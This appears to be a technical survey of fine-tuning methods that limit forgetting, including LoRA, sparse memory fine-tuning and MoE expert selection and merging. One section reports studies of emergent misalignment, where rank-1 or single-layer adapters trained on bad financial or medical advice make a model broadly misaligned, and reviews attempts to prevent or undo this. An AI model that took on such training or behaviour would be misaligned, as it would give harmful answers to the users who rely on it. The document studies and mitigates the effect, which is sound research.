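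*VeFA* (2025) found intruders in another model across several language tasks. It also found that the number of intruders in a layer does not always match their combined strength, so counting them can mislead. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) predicts how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. The prediction was within a factor of two in 82.2% of layers, and forgetting began to rise sharply at about the predicted point. Using the prediction to limit each layer's update cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, with no loss on the new task.

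A higher configured rank does not guarantee a more widely spread update. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured effective rank, which in the form they use is

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the update's energy, or squared strength, in direction $i$. If one direction carries 90% of the energy, the effective rank is below 1.24, even in a rank-64 adapter. They found effective ranks far below the configured ones. Adding a penalty that encouraged a more even spread improved predictions on Wikipedia text at every tested rank of 16 or more. However, Shuttleworth and colleagues had concluded that effective rank alone could not explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

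Results conflict when a model learns several tasks in a row. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging the adapter into the weights after each one and starting a new adapter for the next. LoRA lost old abilities faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each new adapter added its own intruder dimensions. They conclude that developers should keep adapters for different tasks separate, which also preserves the option of removing them.

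By contrast, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in BERT, a similar small model, average forgetting was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% compared with 59.5%. If the sequence had four tasks, these figures imply that full fine-tuning averaged about 79% just after learning each task and LoRA only about 60%. LoRA forgot little in this experiment partly because it had learned much less.

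### Broad misbehaviour from a very small adapter

Emergent misalignment shows more directly that an update confined to a few weights can still have broad effects. Turner and colleagues produced it in 2025 with a single rank-1 adapter, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the same work found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on data such as bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

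Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the rank-1 result in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. A rank-1 adapter on a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix (5,120 is the length of the model's token vectors) has 10,240 numbers, compared with about 14 billion in the whole model. They set $\alpha$ to 256 so that these few numbers could have a strong effect. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score them from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Both the rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter applied throughout the model produced broad misalignment.

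They also tried to reverse the effect by training on good financial advice. At first, about 40 examples seemed to restore the model and make it resist being misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the answers were of similar length, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the researchers could misalign the model again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured size of the effect also shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with different judges or thresholds.

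A tiny adapter can change a model's behaviour because the change may require little new information. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at small ranks, because this training needs very little capacity. An adapter that makes a model reckless doesn't have to contain facts about crime or dictators, because the frozen weights already contain them.

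Under the rank-1 formula, an unrelated prompt receives much of the correction if its vectors point in similar directions to those in the training data, which suggests how the effect could spread. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found evidence consistent with this. Fine-tuning tended to shift the internal vectors for training and test prompts in more similar ways when those vectors overlapped more. The prompts' vectors before fine-tuning also helped to predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards. These correlations do not show that overlap causes the misbehaviour.

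Limiting the adapter to one layer does not prevent the spread either. The post *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that single-layer adapters can produce emergent misalignment. Adding fixed vectors derived from those adapters to the model's internal vectors, a technique called steering, reproduced only part of the effect. The full behaviour may also depend on how the adapter's correction varies between tokens and how the unchanged layers process it.

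### Where an update is stored and where it acts

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared changing a model's weights with changing its activations, the vectors those weights produce as the model processes text. The experiments used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and began before any harmful fine-tuning.

Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference formed what the paper calls a persona subspace. The directions found in four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would.

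During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf removed this subspace from the activations in three of the model's 48 layers. If the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - PP^\top h.$$

Removing the persona subspace reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the persona subspace to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers rose as more was added, up to 45.4%.

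Nadaf then removed the same subspace from the gradients instead, so that training could not change the weights along it. This made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared to 26.7% without the restriction.

A restriction on weights can fail in this way because the rest of the model keeps processing the change. Suppose an update alters a layer's output by a vector $\delta$ with no component in the persona subspace, so that $P^\top\delta = 0$. A later layer $f$ receives $h + \delta$ instead of $h$, and in general

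$$P^\top\big(f(h+\delta) - f(h)\big) \neq 0.$$

The later layer can therefore turn the permitted change into a forbidden one, even if its own weights are frozen. Removing the subspace from activations also removes whatever earlier layers added to it, regardless of which weights were responsible.

The two experiments are not exactly comparable, because the activation runs trained adapters on seven types of matrix, while the gradient runs trained only the two types that write into the vector passed between layers. More seriously, removing the subspace from activations also eliminated the narrow behaviour the model was supposed to learn. Its adherence to the bad-advice task, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.902 to 0, whereas it was 0.819 when Nadaf restricted the gradients. The intervention may have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice at all, instead of stopping bad advice from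 spreading. A model trained on harmless data still learned its task under the same intervention, but that does not rule out this explanation.

Timing also mattered. Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model reduced the misbehaviour by only 36%. Editing the trained weights to remove it did not work either. When Nadaf measured the persona directions in one edited model, about 97% had re-formed inside the cleared subspace.

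*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* adds evidence that misbehaviour can depend heavily on a few attention heads even when the update is spread across the model. Its adapters covered both the attention and feed-forward blocks of a 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers replaced the outputs of five of the model's 576 attention heads with those of the original model. In the model trained on risky financial advice, this reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, while replacing random heads in the same layers gave an average of 55.3%. For medical advice the reduction was smaller, from 38.9% to 22.9%. These tests used only nine prompts. A head's output also depends on the layers below it, so the results show where the update takes effect but don't identify the weights that store it.

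It may still be possible to identify the important weights directly. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored each weight by its estimated contribution to a response $x$:

$$I(W_{ij}, x) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}.$$

A negative score means that, to a first approximation, setting the weight to zero would make the response less likely. To find weights involved in emergent misalignment, the researchers used answers from models already fine-tuned on bad advice. They excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks, set the remaining high-scoring ones to zero in the original model, and then fine-tuned it.

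This reduced emergent misalignment in all three subjects tested, which were medicine, finance and extreme sports. Pruning weights identified in one subject often reduced the misalignment caused by training on another, while pruning random weights did not help. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, unlike those in Nadaf's activation experiment.

The weights that matter therefore seem to be localised, but Orgad and colleagues selected them individually from the attention and feed-forward matrices. This sparse set may not coincide with a layer, an expert or any other part that a developer could freeze as a unit. The method also requires examples of the misbehaviour in advance, although these can come from a different subject than the new training data because of the transfer between subjects.

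## Choosing which modules an update may change

A model's structure divides its parameters into parts, but the developer still chooses which parts to train. Some choices cause much more forgetting than others, even in the same model. The clearest evidence comes from memory layers, whose parts are far smaller than experts.

### Memory layers

A memory layer replaces a feed-forward block with a large table. Each row of the table, called a slot, has a key $u_i$ and a value $v_i$, both of which are learned vectors. For a token vector $x$, the layer computes a query $q(x)$, retrieves the $k$ slots whose keys match it best, and combines their values:

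$$y = \sum_{i \in I(x)} s_i(x)\,v_i, \qquad s(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(u_i \cdot q(x)\big)_{i \in I(x)}.$$

Here $I(x)$ is the set of retrieved slots. A learned gate then adjusts the result. The formula resembles that of an MoE layer, and Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, describe a memory layer as an MoE layer with many small experts. They gave one layer of a 22-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter design a table of a million slots. Four heads retrieve 32 slots each, so a token uses at most 128 slots, or about 0.013% of the table. By comparison, a token in OLMoE uses an eighth of the experts in each layer.

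Memory layers build each key from two halves because comparing every query with a million whole keys would be slow. The version in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) has two lists of 128 half-keys, which combine into 16,384 slots. The layer also splits the query in half and compares the halves with 256 half-keys instead of comparing the whole query with 16,384 whole keys.

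Dividing a model into small parts does not by itself limit how much of it an update changes. A batch of 64 texts with 64 tokens each can trigger up to 524,288 retrievals from a memory layer, and Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the layer still caused catastrophic forgetting. They suspect that some memory slots serve general purposes, such as handling syntax, so overwriting them harms the model's performance on unrelated text.

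### Scoring the slots

Their remedy, sparse memory fine-tuning, trains only the slots that the new data uses much more than ordinary text does. It ranks slots by TF-IDF, a score from document search that picks out words that are frequent in one document but rare in others. For slot $i$, the score is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log\frac{|B|+1}{n_B(i)+1}.$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model retrieves slot $i$ on the current batch. $B$ is a fixed set of background batches, and $n_B(i)$ is the number of those batches on which the model retrieves slot $i$ at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 random batches of general pretraining text for $B$.

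Suppose a batch makes 1,000 retrievals in total, including these:

| Slot | Retrievals in this batch | Background batches that use the slot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 9 | 0.092 |
| C | 30 | 499 | 0.021 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0.014 |

If an update can train only two of these slots, the rule picks B and C. A rule that only counted retrievals would pick A and C, and so would change A, which every background batch uses.

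The method then blocks the gradient for all but the $t$ highest-scoring slots. It replaces each value with

$$\tilde v_i = m_i v_i + \mathrm{sg}(v_i) - \mathrm{sg}(m_i v_i),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a chosen slot and 0 for any other, and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. For a chosen slot, the last two terms cancel and $v_i$ trains as usual. For any other slot, only $\mathrm{sg}(v_i)$ remains, which has the same value but no gradient. All retrieved slots therefore still contribute to the output, but only $t$ of them can change.

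The keys and the rest of the model stay frozen, so an old text still retrieves the same slots, and this design has no equivalent of router drift.

### Forgetting under different rules

In the main experiment, the models learned 1,000 TriviaQA facts one at a time. Each batch contained 64 paraphrases of one fact, and the sparse rule trained 500 slots per batch. Lin and colleagues then tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions, using F1, which measures the overlap between an answer and the correct one. F1 fell by 89% of its starting value with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, and 11% with the sparse rule.

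These figures do not isolate the rule, because only the sparse method used a model with a memory layer. Full fine-tuning and LoRA used an ordinary model pretrained on the same data. Comparisons within the memory model are more informative:

- When Lin and colleagues trained all of its weights, the loss on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, rose to 3.87. With the sparse rule it stayed below 1.5.
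- Training every retrieved slot taught the model about as much as training the top 500, but caused more forgetting.
- Choosing the same number of slots by retrieval count alone also taught about as much and caused more forgetting. With only 50 slots, this rule learned less than TF-IDF as well.

So the memory layer made a selective update possible, but much of the protection came from the rule.

The methods also used different optimisers, with AdamW for both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and plain gradient descent for the sparse rule. This matters because the sparse rule trains different slots with every batch, and AdamW's momentum could keep changing a slot trained on one fact while the model learns the next. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse rule still caused less forgetting than the other methods when all of them used AdamW, and that using plain gradient descent for the sparse rule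 reduced its forgetting further.

Even with plain gradient descent, the other methods scored lower on the 1,000 facts than the sparse rule, which scored above 0.7. At very low learning rates, they scored 0.36 on the facts and 0.14 on NaturalQuestions. LoRA's best score on the facts was 0.58, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.09. Full fine-tuning reached 0.65 on the facts, but its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01.

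A fact seems to need few slots. Lin and colleagues typically found 100 to 500 slots that the model retrieved both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the matching question. For a question about the length of a swimmer's ban, there were 477 such slots, but training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. The rule chose many of the shared slots without having seen the question.

The method also worked on longer texts. The models trained on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, each expanded into synthetic variations, and were then tested on 100 questions about them. The rule trained 10,000 slots per batch, or 1% of the table. All three methods could reach the same accuracy on the questions, but the sparse rule caused much less forgetting.

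### Adding memory to a pretrained model

Most existing models have no memory layers. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct by replacing the feed-forward blocks in three of its layers with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they first trained the new layers on general conversations to restore its abilities. Then they taught it new facts by training only selected memory slots.

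They also tested a score based on KL divergence. If $p_i$ is the slot's share of retrievals in the batch and $b_i$ is its share of use in the background, the score is

$$p_i \log\frac{p_i}{b_i}.$$

The background share $b_i$ is the number of background batches that use slot $i$, plus one, divided by the sum of that quantity over all slots. The TF-IDF and KL scores can rank general-purpose slots differently. Slot A in the example above has a TF-IDF score of zero because every background batch uses it. If the sum over all slots is 100,000, slot A's background share is about 0.01, while its share of the batch is 0.06. Its KL score is then 0.107, slightly higher than slot B's 0.106, so the KL rule would train slot A first.

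TF-IDF preserved performance on NaturalQuestions better than the KL score did when the model trained on TriviaQA. The KL score made learning steadier when the model trained on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Goyal and colleagues attribute the extra forgetting on TriviaQA to a conflict between strong gradients and a KL constraint that keeps the model close to the background. But the KL score only chooses which slots to train and does not constrain the model to stay close to the background. Another possible explanation is that the KL score chose more general-purpose slots.

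Full fine-tuning raised the loss on GSM8K in both settings. It also learned less than the sparse rules over the few hundred training steps, which suggests that it was poorly configured. Goyal and colleagues reported the results only as curves and did not compare the method with LoRA. The experiment shows that memory layers can work in a model that did not start with them, but it is weak evidence of how much the sparse rule protects the model.

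### Selecting experts by their traffic

For MoE models, the best-known rule is Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning, which *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* introduced in 2024. Before training, the method runs about 131,000 tokens of the new data through the model and scores every routed expert in each layer. One score is the average routing weight that the expert receives. The other is its share of selections,

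$$r_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbf{1}[i \in S(x_t)]}{K},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $K$ the number of routed experts that each token uses. The method takes experts from the top of the ranking until their scores add up to a threshold $p$, then freezes everything else, including the router. If the highest shares are 0.10, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04 and $p$ is 0.2, it trains the first three. At this threshold, which the researchers used in their main experiments, up to 80% of the selections for the new task's own tokens still go to frozen experts.

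The rule depends on different tasks using different experts. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six routed experts per token in each layer, two samples from the same task shared nearly all of their six main experts, while samples from different tasks shared almost none. The method trained an average of 2 to 15 experts per layer, depending on the task.

The two selection scores gave slightly different results. Selecting by routing weight gave an average of 50.2 on the new tasks, 0.8 points higher than selecting by share, and 60.6 on general ability, 0.9 points lower. LoRA did worse on both, at 44.9 and 59.1.

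To test whether the choice of experts mattered, the researchers replaced the selected experts with the same number of random ones. Scores on the new tasks fell by 2.8 or 4.4 points, depending on the metric, and more than half of the drop came from Cherokee translation. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) found a similar effect with adapters on OLMoE. Accuracy on GSM8K was 0.291 with adapters on the eight busiest experts in each layer and 0.279 with adapters on 16 random experts. Both comparisons show that training busy experts improves learning on a new task more than training random ones, but neither measures whether it reduces forgetting.

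### Several domains in one model

*Dynamic Expert Specialization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether expert selection protects other abilities. Its method, DES-MoE, trains one model on six domains together and uses a different set of experts for each. For each domain, the method counts how many tokens each expert processes and selects the experts with at least 60% of the busiest expert's count. For example, if the busiest expert receives 30% of the mathematics tokens, training on mathematics may change any expert that receives at least 18%. The method updates these counts during training and duplicates experts selected for more than one domain.

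Training has three phases. For the first 20% of the steps, the router and the shared layers train. The experts are frozen during this phase according to the paper's equations, but its diagram shows them training too. From 20% to 70%, the router and the selected experts train. After that, only the selected experts train. An extra loss keeps the router near its original behaviour, and the weight of this loss falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.3 when the router freezes.

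Li, Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V2-Lite and removed one component at a time:

| Method | Average on new tasks | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.6 | 55.5 |
| DES-MoE | 51.6 | 62.4 |
| DES-MoE without expert selection | 47.3 | 55.6 |
| DES-MoE without the adaptive router | 48.9 | 59.8 |

Without expert selection, DES-MoE preserved general ability no better than full fine-tuning did. This is the most direct evidence that an MoE architecture needs a suitable training rule to limit forgetting. The router mattered too, but only in combination with DES-MoE's other components. Adding the same router to Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning lowered the general ability score from 58.6 to 57.3.

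The paper claims that DES-MoE reduces forgetting by 89% compared with full fine-tuning as the number of domains grows from two to six, but its own figures imply a reduction of about 98%. Over that range, general ability fell by 6.2 points with full fine-tuning (from 61.7 to 55.5) and by 0.1 points with DES-MoE (from 62.5 to 62.4). A result this good from a single model needs replication, especially since, under the paper's equations, the shared layers train for a fifth of the run. The experiment also mixed the domains throughout training, so it does not show how well the method would protect one domain while the model learned the next.

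### New languages and old ones

Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, tested expert selection on language adaptation, where both learning and forgetting are easy to measure. They first continued pretraining OLMoE on seven languages. Routing differed clearly between languages only in the last layers, and languages that shared more vocabulary tended to use more similar experts. They then adapted the model to six more languages by training experts associated with a related language it already knew. For Estonian, for example, they trained experts associated with Finnish.

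The researchers assigned an expert to the language that used it most often if that language's rate was more than one percentage point above the next highest. They trained only these experts and the routers in the last two of the 16 layers. Another version also trained the five experts per layer that were used most across all seven languages. The table gives average accuracy on MultiBLiMP, a grammar test, over the six new languages after training on 300 million tokens of each.

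| Parts trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.9 |
| Random experts in the last two layers | 73.8 |
| Language-specific experts | 78.7 |
| Language-specific and generally busy experts | 83.6 |
| All experts in the last two layers | 84.6 |
| Whole model | 89.7 |

Choosing experts well helped, since updating random ones left the model worse than before. But the most useful experts to add were those that all languages use, and the TF-IDF rule avoids such general-purpose parts. Updating the experts that most help learning may therefore put old abilities at risk.

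Khandelwal and colleagues measured forgetting in longer runs of 800 million tokens. The table compares full fine-tuning with the version that includes generally busy experts, and averages the losses over the seven old languages.

| New language | Gain, selected experts | Loss on old languages, selected experts | Gain, whole model | Loss on old languages, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 4.6 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 1.4 |
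| Estonian | 15.5 | 0.8 | 29.4 | 2.5 |
| Marathi | 10.6 | 12.4 | 20.6 | 1.8 |
| Slovak | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| Ukrainian | 2.8 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 1.0 |
| Urdu | 9.1 | 0.4 | 13.4 | 1.0 |

Selective training caused less forgetting in five of the six cases, but the model also learned less in all of them. For Catalan and Slovak, the gain per point of forgetting was about the same with either method, and for Ukrainian it was lower with selected experts. Only the Estonian and Urdu results suggest a better trade-off. As with LoRA, part of the protection may come from learning less.

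Marathi is a serious exception. After selective training on it, accuracy fell from 96.0 to 71.1 on Russian and from 94.0 to 74.4 on Czech, but stayed at 97.2 on Hindi, the language used to choose the experts. Training the generally busy experts does not seem to explain the damage by itself, because they were also trained for the other five languages without similar losses. Khandelwal and colleagues selected learning rates by performance on the new language, which would not have revealed the damage to Russian and Czech.

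### When training only the experts failed

Despite the case for training experts, an earlier experiment suggests that training them alone can limit learning. "ST-MoE: Designing Stable and Transferable Sparse Expert Models" (2022) compared training different parts of a Google model on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Training only attention, only the ordinary feed-forward blocks, or everything outside the expert layers worked about as well as training the whole model. Training only the expert layers, which held about 80% of the parameters, gave much worse results. The training loss was also much higher, so the model fit even the new data poorly. The experiment did not measure forgetting, so it does not show whether training only the experts protects old abilities.

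Later models have finer-grained experts, which may explain why they did better. ST-MoE had 32 experts in each expert layer and sent each token to at most two, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 64 routed experts and sends each token to six. "Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning" tested this explanation by tying similar experts together so that the router had to select them as a group. As the groups grew, mathematics performance fell faster with selective training than with full fine-tuning. This supports the explanation, but the experiment only simulated coarse experts, and a model pretrained with larger experts might have learned to use them better.

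The ST-MoE paper suggests a different reason. Only every fourth feed-forward block in the model had experts, so training the experts changed few of its layers. The language study's results fit this explanation. The study trained only the last two layers of OLMoE, and training every expert there gave about 60% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Small experts like OLMoE's make selection more precise, but an update may also need to change many layers to teach the model enough.

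### The cost of selection

A selection rule needs information about what to protect or how the new data divides into domains. DES-MoE needs a domain label for every example, and Li, Wang and colleagues expect it to work less well when domains are similar. The language method needs a related language that the model already handles. Sparse memory fine-tuning needs a background corpus. When Lin and colleagues used the TriviaQA training questions as the background, the model learned about as much as it did with general text but forgot more. Using NaturalQuestions, the test on which they wanted to preserve performance, worked about as well as general text.

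General text may do little to protect abilities that the model rarely uses. With 1,000 background batches, the logarithm in the TF-IDF score is 6.9 for a slot that no batch uses and 6.2 for a slot that one batch uses, so the rule treats the two almost alike. Slots that help a model refuse harmful requests could be among those rarely used, because ordinary web text contains few such exchanges. A developer could add refusals to the background, but none of these selection experiments measured refusals or broad misbehaviour.

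The background in sparse memory fine-tuning also stays fixed, so it does not protect facts learned earlier in the same run. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) reports this problem in a related design, a 48-layer MoE model with a memory that looks up short sequences of tokens. Over seven tasks, training only this memory changed the rest of the model's internal vectors two to four times less than LoRA did. But the model learned the tasks less well, and the tasks stored in the memory interfered with one another.

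A developer could instead train the selection rule. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a policy to choose which layers to update as the model reads 100 passages in turn. A version rewarded only for learning each new passage had a retention score of 14.6%. With an added reward for remembering earlier passages, retention stayed almost constant. However, both versions mainly chose the last layer, so the choice of layer probably does not explain most of the difference.

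Selection can also exclude parts that the new task needs. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* reports that removing the least-used quarter of the experts lowered performance by more than 10%, so an expert can matter even if few tokens use it. In the same paper, Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning often scored no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the new task. On Qwen3-30B, for example, it averaged 62.7 on difficult mathematics and science questions, compared with 66.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the paper describes the method as passing gradients through whichever experts each token selects, rather than through a fixed set chosen in advance, so these results may not apply to the original version.

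## Training experts separately and joining them afterwards

Selection rules limit which parts of a network an update may change, but the network still trains as a whole. Developers can instead train each expert in its own copy of the network and join the copies afterwards, so that no expert receives a gradient from another domain's data. But the joined model has only one set of shared layers, and it adds up the outputs of several experts on the same token. An ability can therefore get worse even if the expert that supports it never changes.

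### Branch-Train-MiX

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of Meta's Llama-2 7B, a dense model. They continued pretraining one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. Training could change every weight in a copy, and two of the copies lost a great deal of knowledge. On TriviaQA, the original model scored 58.5, the mathematics copy 37.1 and the code copy 29.9.

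To join the three copies, the researchers made each copy's feed-forward block an expert and added the original model's block as a fourth. They averaged all the other weights and added a router that selects two experts per token. They then trained the whole model on 80 billion tokens, which covered all three domains and included some of Llama-2's original pretraining data.

They compared the result with a dense model and with MoE models that started from four identical copies of the original feed-forward block:

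| Model | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| Dense model, same data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Four identical experts, same data | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
| Four identical experts, mixed data throughout | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) did better than the dense model, but it used about 11 billion parameters per token instead of about 7 billion. The models with four identical experts are a better control because they are the same size as BTX. One trained on the new domains first and the full mixture afterwards, and its knowledge score ended below that of the original Llama-2. The other kept its knowledge as well as BTX did by training on the full mixture, old data included, from start to finish, though this took about 9% more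 computing time.

In shorter runs, freezing the four experts during the joint stage made almost no difference to the average score (34.7, against 34.6 when they could change). The joint stage therefore seems mainly to adapt the averaged attention layers and the router. It did not make the router match each expert to its subject. Without a balancing loss, the router hardly used the code expert, and with one, it sent many tokens from primary-school mathematics problems to the code expert and the original Llama-2 expert.

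The joint stage also requires all the data in one place and updates weights that every domain uses. To add a domain later, a developer would have to repeat the joint stage.

### FlexOlmo and the anchor expert

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed the joint stage so that organisations could contribute experts without sharing their data. Each contributor starts with the same public 7-billion-parameter model and turns each of its feed-forward blocks into two identical experts. One expert in each pair and the attention layers stay frozen, while the other expert trains on the contributor's data. Because every new expert learns to produce useful outputs in combination with the same frozen expert, experts from different contributors should also combine well with one another.

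Each expert has its own row in the router matrix. A contributor trains the row $r_i$ for the new expert, while the anchor's row $r_{\text{pub}}$ stays fixed. Joining the experts then only requires stacking the rows:

$$W_r = \begin{bmatrix} r_{\text{pub}} \\ r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_n \end{bmatrix}.$$

The contributors' rows were never trained together, so new experts may score too highly once they are joined. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias $b_i$ to each new expert's score, so that it ranks above the anchor only if $r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$.

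In a version with experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the joined model's average score was 46.7 when the experts were trained with an anchor and 38.8 without one. Its mathematics score was 51.5 with the anchor and 19.3 without it. Experts trained without an anchor had drifted too far apart to combine well, so the joined model lost much of what they had learned.

The full version has eight experts and 37 billion parameters in total, and it runs four experts per token. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary dense copy of the public model on each contributor's data. The copy trained on code scored 29.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 55.9 before that training, while the joined model scored 58.8.

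Joining the experts still damaged one group of abilities, reading comprehension and answering factual questions. The average score on five tests of these abilities fell from 58.8 in the public model to 53.2 in the joined one, even though the public expert and the attention layers had not changed. Shi and colleagues then trained only the router, on public text that included passages resembling the contributors' data, and the average rose to 59.8. The old abilities were still present, but the new experts had interfered with them on inputs the public expert used to handle alone.

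A clear benefit of strict freezing is that a contribution can be withdrawn. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on its performance on other tasks. No shared weights had been trained on the news data, so deleting the expert and its router row removed everything the model had learned from that data.

### How BAR works

FlexOlmo joins experts during pretraining. *Train Separately, Merge Together*, by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and two American universities, extends the idea to post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to hold conversations, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers applied their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), to a dense 7-billion-parameter chat model, adding four domains: mathematics, code, safety and tool use (calling external functions in a fixed format).

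As in FlexOlmo, each domain has its own two-expert model. One expert is a frozen anchor with the finished chat model's feed-forward weights. The other is new and starts from the same model's weights before post-training, so it initially has no chat training.

Mathematics and code go through three stages. Mid-training is further pretraining on domain text, here up to 50 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning follows, and then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. Tool use and safety have only supervised fine-tuning. The shared layers become trainable step by step:

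| Stage | Domains | Shared layers that train |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Mathematics, code | None |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All four | Embeddings and output head |
| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code | All, including attention |

After training, the four domains have different versions of the shared layers, and BAR averages them. If $W_0$ is a shared matrix at the start and $\Delta W_i$ is its change in domain $i$, the joined model uses

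$$\bar{W} = W_0 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} \Delta W_i.$$

Only the mathematics and code experts went through reinforcement learning, so $\Delta W_i$ is zero for attention in the other two domains. The joined model's attention therefore contains a quarter of the change from mathematics and a quarter of the change from code.

This dilution did not erase the gains from reinforcement learning. The joined model scored 56.2 on mathematics, compared with 55.8 for the mathematics expert with its anchor. This may be because the attention weights moved very little, since the learning rate for reinforcement learning was less than a hundredth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning.

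Averaging entire dense models that had gone through mid-training produced a model that could barely function. It scored 6.5 overall, compared with 36.9 when the models had not gone through mid-training. BAR avoids this problem by keeping the feed-forward blocks, the only parts it updates during mid-training, as separate experts.

Finally, BAR freezes everything except the router and trains it on 5% of the supervised fine-tuning data, sampled from every domain. This step takes little compute, but whoever joins the experts needs some data from each domain, a requirement that FlexOlmo had avoided.

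### Results at 7 billion parameters

The researchers grouped 19 benchmarks into seven categories and averaged the category scores. The table leaves out knowledge and reasoning, which changed less.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Continual post-training | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
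| BTX | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Retraining, post-training only | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

Continual post-training trains the dense chat model on the new domains one after another. BAR scored 3.8 points higher overall, but the comparison is uneven because the dense model had no mid-training. Mathematics and code, the two domains in which BAR had mid-training, account for about two thirds of the gap.

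The models also differ in size. BAR, with five experts, has an estimated 24 billion parameters. The estimate is based on FlexOlmo, which uses the same 7-billion-parameter design and has 37 billion parameters with eight experts, so each extra expert adds about 4.3 billion. BAR scored 49.1 with all five experts running on every token, which takes more than three times as many active parameters as the dense models use.

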